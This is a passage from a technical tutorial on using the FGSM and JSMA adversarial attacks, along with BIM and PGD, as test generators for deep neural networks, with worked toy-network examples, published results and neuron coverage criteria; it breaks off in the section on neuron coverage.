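# FGSM and JSMA as Test Generators for Deep Neural Networks

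## Tests, correct answers and adversarial examples

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) are algorithms that alter an input slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. Machine-learning researchers devised both as attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the FGSM, and *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the JSMA. Software testers have since used both to generate test cases, because they readily produce inputs on which a network fails. Testers also use these inputs to evaluate proposed measures of how thorough a test set is, reasoning that such a measure should rise when the set includes inputs that make the network fail.

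### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier maps each input to one label from a fixed list. For example, a digit classifier takes the pixel values of a handwritten numeral and returns one of the labels 0 to 9. A deep neural network computes the label through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. One popular activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer has one neuron per class, which outputs that class's score, and the network returns the label of the class with the highest score.

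*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network with two inputs, three neurons in its first hidden layer and all biases at zero. The first neuron has weights 4 and 1, so for the input (0, 1) its sum is 4·0 + 1·1 = 1, and its output is 1. The second has weights 0 and −2, so its sum is −2, which ReLU turns into an output of 0. The first neuron is therefore active on this input, and the second is not. Coverage criteria for neural networks count events of roughly this kind.

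Training sets the network's weights and biases $\theta$ using labelled examples and a loss function $J(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly the network does on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is near zero when the probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The backpropagation algorithm applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to compute the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight and bias increases. Training repeatedly adjusts them all by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

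The backward pass can continue past the first layer's weights to the input. One more application of the chain rule gives $\nabla_x J$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel. A researcher can then hold the weights fixed and change the pixels to increase the loss. Papernot and colleagues explain that the attacks before theirs took the gradients that normally update the network's parameters and used them to update the input. The FGSM works this way, while the JSMA uses the derivatives of the class scores rather than of the loss.

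Both algorithms need full access to the network's weights, which a developer testing their own network already has. Assuming that an attacker has this access is a strong assumption, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, remarks of such "white-box" attacks in general.

### The parts of a test

To test a program, a tester runs it on an input, compares the output with the expected output, and records a verdict of pass or fail. Whatever decides whether the output is correct is called a test oracle. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021), a literature review, divides the oracle into the information it uses and the procedure that turns this information into a verdict. For a sorting routine, the information is the rule that each item must be no smaller than the one before it and that no item may be missing, and the procedure is a short loop.

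A digit classifier has no such rule. If anyone could write down which arrays of pixels are sevens, there would be no need to train a network, so a person has to look at each picture and label it. Developers usually set aside some of their labelled data for testing, but once they have used it, each new test input needs a new label. Some labels are very hard to obtain. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of malware detection, where even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program is malicious without executing it, and executing it under observation in a sandbox is slow. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a branch of research on choosing which few inputs to label.

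Testers faced this problem long before neural networks, and one of their solutions is the metamorphic relation, a property that must hold between the outputs for related inputs. Since sin(x) equals sin(π − x), a tester can catch a faulty sine routine by comparing its outputs for x and π − x, without knowing the correct value of either. Pei and colleagues instead ran several independently built networks on the same input. If one self-driving system turns left where the others turn right, at least one is probably wrong. Tests made with the FGSM or the JSMA rely on the simpler relation that a slightly altered picture of a seven is still a picture of a seven.

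### Coverage in ordinary software

An oracle determines whether a test passed, but not how many tests are enough. Testers cannot try every input to a program of any significant size, so they need a basis for deciding when to stop. In ordinary software they often use a coverage criterion, which defines what the tests should exercise and measures the share they did exercise. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that at least one test executes, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that at least one test produces. The two can differ even in a very small program. If the only decision is an `if` with no `else`, one test that makes the condition true executes every statement but leaves the false outcome untried, so statement coverage is 100% and branch coverage is 50%.

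Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) explain in *DeepGauge* that a coverage criterion divides the input space into regions that correspond to different internal states of the program. A hundred tests spread over many regions are therefore more likely to find diverse defects than a hundred tests from one region. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a program that misbehaves only when its input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. Random testing would almost never find that input, but a coverage report would list the code behind the condition as unexecuted, so the tester would know which code to target. Some industries include coverage targets in their rules. For example, the European space-software standard ECSS-E-ST-40C requires 100% statement coverage at its two most critical levels.

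Full statement coverage means that the tests ran every statement at least once. It is not evidence that the results were correct, because a statement can produce a wrong value and still count as covered. Judging the results is the job of the oracle, and a test suite can have excellent coverage and a useless oracle, or the reverse.

Code coverage is nearly useless for testing a neural network, because every input runs the same few multiplication and addition routines, while the learned behaviour is in the weights. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input achieved 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting activated neurons instead, and other neuron-based criteria followed. Guo and colleagues find that testers use these criteria much as they use code coverage for ordinary software, both to judge whether a test suite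 is adequate and to guide the generation of new tests. To generate tests, a tool mutates existing inputs, favours the changes that raise coverage, and stops when it reaches a chosen threshold or uses up its computing budget.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a deliberately altered input that a network misclassifies although its true class has not changed. The literature uses the term more loosely. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues report that one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of their "adversarial examples", which means it classified the other 10.6% correctly. It is safer to call any output of the FGSM or the JSMA an attack input, and to keep "adversarial example" for the attack inputs that succeed.

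In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. They call the 2014 date given in many papers a misconception. NIST traces the field to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. For neural networks, the credit belongs to two groups that independently had the idea of following gradients in 2013. Biggio's group wanted to know how an adversary might evade spam and malware detectors. Christian Szegedy and his colleagues were trying to interpret what deep networks learn. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible. Szegedy's group also coined the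 term "adversarial examples".

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that very small changes to an image should not alter its true class. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, and so discard everything below 1/255 of the brightness range. If no pixel changes by more than the storage format would discard, a sensible classifier has no reason to change its answer. Their experiments on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, go far beyond this and shift pixels by up to a quarter of the full range. They justify these larger changes on the grounds that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. For other kinds of image, someone would have to check again that people can still recognize the altered versions.

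### From attack to test

To turn an attack into a test, the tester picks a seed input $x$, an image with a known label $y$. The attack computes a small perturbation $\delta$ and returns the attack input $x' = x + \delta$. The tester reuses $y$ as the expected output for $x'$, runs the network on $x'$, and reports a failure if the predicted label is not $y$. The network must classify the seed correctly, since otherwise the failure existed before the attack.

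The oracle's information is the copied label, and its procedure is a check for equality. Copying labels in this way predates its use in testing. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on their own attack inputs, and described the stand-in for a human annotator as a heuristic labeler that "copies labels from nearby points". A single human label can serve any number of tests, but all of those tests lie close to inputs that somebody has already labelled. Pei and colleagues make this criticism of adversarial inputs in general, which must either involve only tiny changes or be checked by a person.

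The FGSM dates from December 2014 and the JSMA from November 2015, and neither paper concerned software testing. In 2017, *DeepXplore*, by Pei and colleagues, introduced neuron coverage and used adversarial inputs as an example of poor coverage. Its own generated inputs exceeded the coverage of the same number of adversarial inputs by 33.2% on average. By March 2018, adversarial examples were being used to evaluate the coverage criteria themselves. Ma and colleagues added inputs from the FGSM, the JSMA and two other attacks to ordinary test data, and took the resulting rise in coverage under their new criteria as a sign that the criteria respond to defects. *Antidote or Placebo?*, by Ren, Song and colleagues, still used sensitivity to adversarial examples to judge coverage criteria in October 2026, by then on language models.

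Testers have used attack inputs to find failures, to measure whether a test suite is adequate, and to estimate how dependable a network is. Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the others.

Finding failures is the most modest aim of testing. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell define a service failure as the event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. For a classifier, a failure is a wrong output on a particular input, whereas a fault is the defect in the network, its data or its training that causes failures. An attack may find a thousand failures that all come from one fault. The testing literature often fails to distinguish the two. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review, the word "fault" can cover adversarial examples, other mispredicted inputs, programmers'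 coding errors and badly chosen training settings.

Attack inputs must meet a higher standard when they are used to measure adequacy, because the results are used to judge a whole test suite or the criterion that scores it. Ma and colleagues conclude that higher coverage by their criteria may indicate a higher chance of detecting defects. The 2026 review reports that most studies of coverage for neural networks test their criteria by how they respond to adversarial examples. It questions whether a suite made up mainly of adversarial edge cases should have higher coverage than one drawn from ordinary data.

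Dependability is harder again, and here two properties are easy to confuse. Robustness means that the network's answer stays right under every allowed perturbation of an input. Reliability is the probability that the network works without failure on the inputs it meets in use, and so it depends on how often each kind of input turns up. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, defines a model's correctness in a similar spirit, as the probability that predicted and true label agree for an input $x$ drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of future data:

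$$E(h) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x) = c(x)],$$

where $h(x)$ is the predicted label and $c(x)$ the true one. The FGSM and the JSMA do not draw from $\mathcal{D}$. They search for trouble near a seed, and the gap between the two kinds of sampling can be enormous. The type of network that misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM inputs in the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues had an error rate of 0.94% on the ordinary MNIST test set. Nobody could work out from the 89.4% how often such a network would misread the digits on real envelopes, since people do not write their postcodes with a perturbation computed from the network's own weights.

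## How FGSM and JSMA compute a test input

Both algorithms start from a seed input, compute how the network's output responds to each pixel, and change pixels accordingly. The FGSM changes every pixel by the same small amount in a single step. The JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount, two at a time, and recomputes the derivatives after each change. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed throughout, so we can omit them from the loss and write $J(x, y)$.

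### A network small enough to attack by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each a brightness between 0 and 1. It has three hidden ReLU neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1.2).$$

The score for class A is $h_1 + h_3$ and the score for class B is $h_2 + h_3$. The third neuron adds the same amount to both scores, so it never affects the label. The difference between the scores is $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $x_1 - x_2$ for every input, so the network outputs A whenever $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$.

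Suppose the true class is A whenever $x_1$ is at least $x_2 - 0.2$. The network's boundary is then in the wrong place, so it misclassifies inputs where $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$ by no more than 0.2. The seed (0.6, 0.5) lies outside that region. Only $h_1$ is active on it, with an output of 0.1, so the scores are 0.1 for A and 0 for B, and the network correctly classifies it as A.

The loss is calculated from probabilities, so the softmax function first converts the scores by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Here, A has a probability of $e^{0.1}/(e^{0.1} + 1) = 0.525$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.525 = 0.644$.

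### FGSM: one small step for every pixel

Goodfellow and colleagues looked for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most when no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$. Mathematicians call the largest change to any single pixel the max norm, or $L_\infty$ norm, of $\delta$. The loss of a deep network is too complicated to maximize exactly, so they replaced it with its linear approximation around the seed:

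$$J(x + \delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(x, y).$$

Each pixel appears in its own term of the sum, so one can choose each $\delta_i$ separately. If $g_i$ is positive, raising the pixel raises the loss, and the best choice is the full $+\epsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, the best choice is $-\epsilon$. Putting all the pixels together gives the formula for the attack input:

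$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The sign function discards the size of each derivative, so a pixel with little effect on the loss changes as much as the most influential one. Changing that pixel less would not allow others to change more, because the limit applies to each pixel separately.

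On the toy network, the gradient of the loss at the seed is (−0.475, 0.475), so darkening the first input or brightening the second raises the loss. The signs are −1 and +1, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the attack input is (0.5, 0.6). Now $h_2$ is active instead of $h_1$, the scores are 0 for A and 0.1 for B, and the network classifies the input as B. The true class is still A, because 0.5 is more than 0.6 − 0.2. The approximation predicts a rise of 0.095 in the loss, and the actual rise is 0.100.

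### Why small changes add up

The method works on images mainly because they have many pixels, an effect that two inputs are too few to show. For a single neuron with weight vector $w$, the perturbation $\delta$ changes the weighted sum by $w \cdot \delta$. If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$, which makes every term of the product positive. If $w$ has $n$ entries with an average magnitude of $m$, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only $\epsilon$.

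An MNIST digit, for example, has $n = 784$ pixels. If the average weight size is $m = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. Random noise of the same size per pixel causes a smaller shift because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift from noise is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.14, which is 28 times smaller.

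Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that linearity is enough to cause adversarial examples, which others had blamed on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The growth argument applies even to a purely linear model, provided it has enough inputs. They also pointed out that designers deliberately choose nearly linear components, such as ReLU, because these make networks easier to train. An attack computed for a linear model should therefore also work against a deep network.

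They first tried the method on logistic regression, a linear two-class model for which the FGSM is exact. Their model distinguished threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% on attack inputs at $\epsilon = 0.25$. At the same $\epsilon$, a shallow softmax classifier for all ten digits, which computes its scores directly from the pixels, misclassified 99.9% of the attack inputs, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The network with the 89.4% error rate mentioned earlier was a maxout network, whose neurons each output the largest of several weighted sums. Its average confidence was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the attack inputs at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

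These 2014 results, for networks trained without any defence, showed that a single step that took little compute was enough. They are weaker evidence for the linear explanation. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested that explanation's central assumption directly. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces joined at kinks, and they devised an algorithm that finds every kink along a straight line between two inputs. The line between an image and its FGSM counterpart crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did, although both images would lie on the same piece if the linear explanation held literally. The gradients along that line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

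So the FGSM works even though the approximation behind it is poor. This is probably because it uses only the signs of the derivatives, and the loss only has to rise overall across the whole step. For example, in the toy network, $h_1$ switches off and $h_2$ switches on at (0.55, 0.55), halfway from the seed to the attack input. The score for A stops falling there, but the score for B starts to rise, so the loss keeps rising.

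### The choice of ε, and what one gradient buys

The FGSM needs one backward pass through the network. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) stresses that the method does not guarantee that the network will misclassify the resulting image. The paper reports a test of the FGSM against the Inception v3 network on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With pixel values from 0 to 255, even $\epsilon = 2$ halved the network's accuracy. Raising $\epsilon$ from 2 to 32 made little difference. Beyond 32, accuracy fell slowly until it was almost zero at $\epsilon = 128$, where people could not recognize the pictures either.

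Increasing $\epsilon$ did not steadily produce more failures on this network. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports an error rate of 63–69% on FGSM images for $\epsilon$ between 2 and 32. That figure includes images the network misclassified before they were altered, about a fifth of the total. A tester who starts only from correctly classified seeds should therefore expect a somewhat lower failure rate.

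The formula contains nothing random, so a given seed and $\epsilon$ always produce the same attack input. A tester can get more inputs from the same gradient by changing $\epsilon$, but they all lie along one line from the seed (apart from any clipping at the ends of the brightness range).

The basic FGSM is untargeted: it pushes the input away from the true class and leaves open which wrong class the network will choose. On ImageNet this often produces dull failures, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. A targeted version picks a wrong class $t$ and takes the step that lowers the loss for that class:

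$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, t)).$$

The target class can be the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the seed. If the attack succeeds, the network then makes a more serious mistake, such as classifying a dog as an airplane. Each target class requires its own gradient and gives its own attack input.

### The iterated forms: BIM and PGD

Because the gradient at the seed is a poor guide to the loss further away, an obvious refinement is to take several shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method (BIM):

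$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the length of a step, and the clipping keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its value in the seed. They moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and ran the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$ steps, which is slightly more than a pixel needs to reach the limit. For $\epsilon = 8$, this makes 10 steps.

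On the toy network, BIM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$ moves the input from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.56, 0.54) and then to (0.52, 0.58). The third step would reach (0.48, 0.62), but clipping moves it back to (0.5, 0.6), the same point FGSM produces. Iteration gains nothing here because the signs of the gradient never change. It helped considerably on Inception v3, where Kurakin and colleagues report that, in large-scale experiments, the iterated attack targeting the least likely class produced images that the network misclassified more than 99% of the time.

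Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the FGSM as a one-step attempt to maximize the loss within the allowed region around the seed. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step as BIM does but starts at a random point in that region and can restart from many others. For each of five images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses were similar, but the final inputs were about as far apart as random points in the region.

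This property is useful to testers because PGD can turn one seed and one $\epsilon$ into many different tests of similar severity. The iterated forms matter even more for measuring robustness, because a single-step attack can make a network seem much more resistant than it is.

### JSMA: derivatives for every class

Papernot and colleagues differentiated all the outputs of the network rather than its loss. For a network $F$ with outputs $F_1, F_2, \dots$, they call the matrix of derivatives

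$$\nabla F(x) = \left[\frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

the forward derivative. Mathematicians know it as the Jacobian, hence the name of the attack. For an MNIST classifier it has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries, each of which gives the effect of one pixel on one class.

The computation runs from the input towards the output. At each layer, it takes the derivatives of the previous layer's outputs with respect to each pixel and multiplies them by the current layer's weights, then by the slope of its activation function. It does not use the seed's label. The attacker specifies only a target class $t$, the wrong answer that the network should give.

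To show how the matrix is useful, Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network to round two inputs to 0 or 1 and compute their logical AND. Its output was 0.11 on the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 on (1, 0.43). Both inputs round to (1, 0), so the second output is wrong. The derivative with respect to the second input spikes in this region and is nearly flat where either input is close to 0. A search guided by the derivative therefore goes directly to the region where a small change in the input has a large effect on the output.

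The JSMA condenses the Jacobian into a saliency map, which gives each pixel a score for how useful it would be to brighten it:

$$S(x, t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left|\displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

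The first condition rejects a pixel if brightening it would lower the output for the target class. The second rejects it if brightening it would raise the total output for the other classes. If a pixel passes both, its score is the product of the sizes of the two effects, so the highest scores go to pixels that strongly raise the target output and strongly lower the others when brightened. A second map, with the inequalities reversed, finds pixels to darken.

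### Why the search uses pairs

In practice very few single pixels pass both conditions, so the JSMA scores pairs. It adds up the derivatives of the two pixels and applies the conditions to the sums. Papernot and colleagues give a numerical example:

| | Effect on target class | Combined effect on other classes | Passes both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | No, it raises the others |
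| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | No, it lowers the target |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | Yes, with a score of 26.55 |

In a pair, each pixel compensates for a minor flaw in the other. Larger groups would offer more combinations, but the number of groups to score grows quickly. An image with 784 pixels already has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs. A colour image sized for Inception v3 has 268,203 input values and about 36 billion pairs, which is why the JSMA is impractical on ImageNet models.

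### The loop

In the literature on the JSMA, $\theta$ stands for the amount by which the attack changes a pixel, and has nothing to do with the network's weights. One run goes as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and pick the best.
3. Add $\theta$ to both pixels, and retire any pixel that has reached 0 or 1.
4. Stop if the network now returns the target class, if the attack has reached its distortion limit, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise go back to step 1.

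The distortion limit is the largest share of pixels that the attack may change. Papernot and colleagues set it to 14.5%, which allows 56 rounds of two pixels, or 112 pixels in total. They set $\theta$ to +1, so each chosen pixel reaches full brightness in one step and is then removed from the search.

The JSMA's greedy search takes the best pair of pixels in each round and never undoes a choice, so it finds a small set of pixels but not necessarily the smallest. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a slower attack that works in the opposite direction, starting with all pixels free to change and repeatedly freezing those that matter least. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, found that on CIFAR-10 this attack changed about 25 values per image, against about 46 for the JSMA, although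 it was too slow for them to run on more than 100 images.

### Scores or probabilities

The formula does not specify whether $F$ means the class scores or the softmax probabilities computed from them, and the choice has a large effect. Probabilities always add up to one, so any gain for the target class equals the total loss for the others. If $F$ means the probabilities, the two conditions are therefore equivalent, and the saliency of a pixel that meets them is the square of its effect on the target.

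Papernot and colleagues used the scores because softmax produces extreme derivatives, which they found less informative. Carlini and Wagner confirmed with them that they switched to probabilities when attacking networks protected by defensive distillation, a retraining method meant to resist attacks. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) compared the two on an MNIST network without defensive distillation. Both versions succeeded on every image, but the original advice was wrong for at least this network, because using probabilities changed 17.9 pixels on average, while using scores changed 52.0.

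In the toy network, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are both inactive at the seed, and a small change to either input leaves them inactive, so the derivative of the score for B is zero everywhere near the seed. With B as the target, both inputs therefore have zero saliency, and a version of JSMA that uses scores cannot choose a first input to change.

When the saliency map uses probabilities, the derivative of B's probability is −0.249 for $x_1$ and +0.249 for $x_2$. The input $x_1$ fails the first condition, so its saliency is 0. The saliency of $x_2$ is 0.249 × 0.249, or about 0.062. This example must use the map for single inputs because the network has only one pair of inputs, and their derivatives cancel. Raising $x_2$ by $\theta = 0.15$ gives the attack input (0.6, 0.65), which the network classifies as B, so JSMA succeeds after one round.

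| | Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Score A | Score B | Network's label | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | A | A |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | (0.5, 0.6) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | B | A |
| JSMA, target B, $\theta = 0.15$ | (0.6, 0.65) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | B | A |

Both attack inputs lie in the strip where the network's boundary is wrong, so both are adversarial examples. But they activate different neurons and will get different scores under a coverage criterion.

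### The original JSMA results

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. They took 10,000 MNIST images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to make LeNet classify each image as each of the nine other digits, for 270,000 attempts in total. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second.

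Zeros, twos and eights were hard to turn into other digits, and ones and sevens were hard to produce as targets. The attack succeeded less often when it darkened pixels instead of brightening them, working in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

The group also asked 349 people to read original and altered digits. Participants correctly classified 95.3% of the original digits and about 90% of the altered ones with distortion below 14.29% (the 112-pixel limit). Above that limit, accuracy fell to 71%.

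The success rate depends on the network. Combey and colleagues ran the same attack on a LeNet-5 with a test accuracy of 99.49%. It reached the target in 87.34% of attempts on the test images, and the successful attempts changed about 45 pixels. On a second model they trained, with a test accuracy of 98.94%, the success rate was 96.7% on the first 1,000 test images. The success rates differed by about nine percentage points even though the two networks had nearly the same design and accuracy, so a tester cannot assume that the published rate will hold for another model.

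### Variants, with and without a target

Combey and colleagues traced some of the failures to the saliency formula. Suppose a network gives the current class a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, a third class 0.01 and every other class 0. Only the current class is worth suppressing. The original map counts all non-target classes equally, so it may choose a pixel because that pixel lowers the scores of classes whose probabilities are already at or near 0.

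Weighted JSMA multiplies each competing class's derivative by that class's probability. Taylor JSMA also accounts for how much each pixel's value can still increase, since a pixel at 0.95 can barely increase. On the MNIST test images, the original attack succeeded 87.34% of the time, the weighted version 96.98%, and the Taylor version 98.68%. Both variants changed fewer pixels than the original.

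A tester who only wants a failure doesn't need a target class, and a badly chosen one wastes effort. Wiyatno and Xu proposed two variants of JSMA that don't require a target. Non-targeted JSMA changes the pixels that most reduce the output for the true class, and stops as soon as the network returns any other label. Maximal JSMA considers every class and both directions of change in each round, then picks the best pair of pixels overall. It also records past changes to avoid alternately brightening and darkening the same pixel.

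On MNIST, the maximal version succeeded on every image and changed 14.9 pixels on average. The non-targeted version typically needed one or two more rounds than the targeted JSMA, but Wiyatno and Xu gave the targeted attack an advantage by trying every target and counting only the easiest.

Combey and colleagues later compared these variants on 1,000 photographs of traffic signs. The non-targeted JSMA made the network misclassify 91.35% of them in about an hour. The maximal version reached 98.44% in about two hours, and a non-targeted form of the Taylor JSMA reached 96.87% in 11 minutes.

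### The two attacks as test generators

The FGSM and the JSMA define a small change differently. The FGSM limits how much each pixel can change, but it can change all of them. The JSMA instead limits the number of pixels that change, known as the $L_0$ distance, and lets each one change as much as it can. On an MNIST digit at $\epsilon = 0.25$, the FGSM may alter all 784 pixels by a quarter of the brightness range, which adds a faint texture to the whole picture. A successful JSMA run turns an average of 32 pixels fully white and leaves the rest unchanged. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance of this kind matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

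The JSMA lets a tester choose which wrong class to target. In a system with ten classes, the tester can target all nine wrong classes for every seed, or only the errors that would cause harm in use. The basic FGSM generates one test per seed and doesn't let the tester choose the wrong class.

The JSMA stops as soon as the network returns the target class, so its successful inputs tend to lie just beyond the network's decision boundary. The FGSM takes its full step even when a shorter one would be enough. When the JSMA fails, it has usually changed as many pixels as it is allowed to, producing a heavily altered digit that the network may still classify correctly. A tester has to decide whether to include these failed inputs in the test suite, along with any FGSM inputs that the network classifies correctly.

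The JSMA needs far more computation than the FGSM. The FGSM needs one gradient per test. An average successful JSMA run on MNIST takes 16 rounds, and each round needs the derivatives of ten outputs and a search over about 300,000 pairs of pixels. Huang and colleagues say the JSMA is slow because it computes the Jacobian, but Papernot and colleagues had timed their own program and found that it spent most of its time building the saliency map from the Jacobian.

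Combey and colleagues took 3,964 seconds on a graphics processor to attack 1,000 MNIST images one at a time with the JSMA, and about 250 seconds to attack them in a single batch. Both are much faster per input than Carlini and Wagner's slower attack, which needed about an hour and a half to produce nine attack inputs from one CIFAR-10 image.

Each attack has settings that the tester must choose, and poor choices can make the test meaningless. For FGSM, the tester must choose $\epsilon$. On the toy network, an $\epsilon$ below 0.05 leaves the seed on the correct side of the network's boundary, so the test passes. An $\epsilon$ above 0.15 moves the seed across both the network's boundary and the true boundary. The correct answer is then B and the network outputs B, but a tester who relies on the label A copied from the seed reports a failure that did not happen.

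The same thing can happen with the JSMA. On the toy network, $\theta$ must lie between 0.1 and 0.3 for the attack to produce a genuine failure in one round. The original setting of +1 would push $x_2$ to full brightness, where the true class is B. On real digits, Wiyatno and Xu found that smaller steps gave attack inputs closer to the seed. When they cut $\theta$ from 1 to 0.1 and capped the change to any pixel at 0.5, the maximal JSMA altered about twice as many MNIST pixels, but the overall (Euclidean) distance from the seed fell from 3.04 to 1.71. The success rate dropped from 100% to 98.2%.

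JSMA also needs a distortion limit, a direction of change, a target class or a non-targeted variant, and a choice between scores and probabilities. BIM and PGD need a step length and a number of steps, and PGD also needs a number of random starts.

A less obvious setting is whether to clip the attack input to the valid brightness range. The FGSM formula can change a black pixel from 0 to −0.25, a value that no image file can hold. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe a widely used implementation of both attacks that makes clipping optional. They ask researchers to report the library version, the attack and the value of every setting, because a high score may mean that the network is robust or only that the implementation of the attack was weak.

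## Coverage criteria that count neuron activations

The targets of a neuron-based coverage criterion are events inside the network, such as a neuron becoming active. To calculate coverage, a tester runs every test through the network and records each neuron's output. For example, suppose the starting suite for the toy network has two tests, (0.6, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9), which the network correctly classifies as A and B. Its three hidden neurons output (0.1, 0, 0) on the first test and (0, 0.7, 0) on the second.

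In the formulas below, $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the test suite, and $\phi(x, n)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues call a neuron activated if its output exceeds a threshold $t$. Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \phi(x, n) > t\}|}{|N|}.$$

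With $t = 0$, the first test activates $h_1$, the second activates $h_2$, and neither activates $h_3$, so the starting suite has an NC of 2/3. The formula printed in the original paper requires a neuron to exceed the threshold on every test, which would give 0/3 here. This must be a mistake, because the paper's text and algorithm both count a neuron after a single activation. *RobOT* (2021), a later paper on testing neural networks, also counts a neuron if at least one test activates it.

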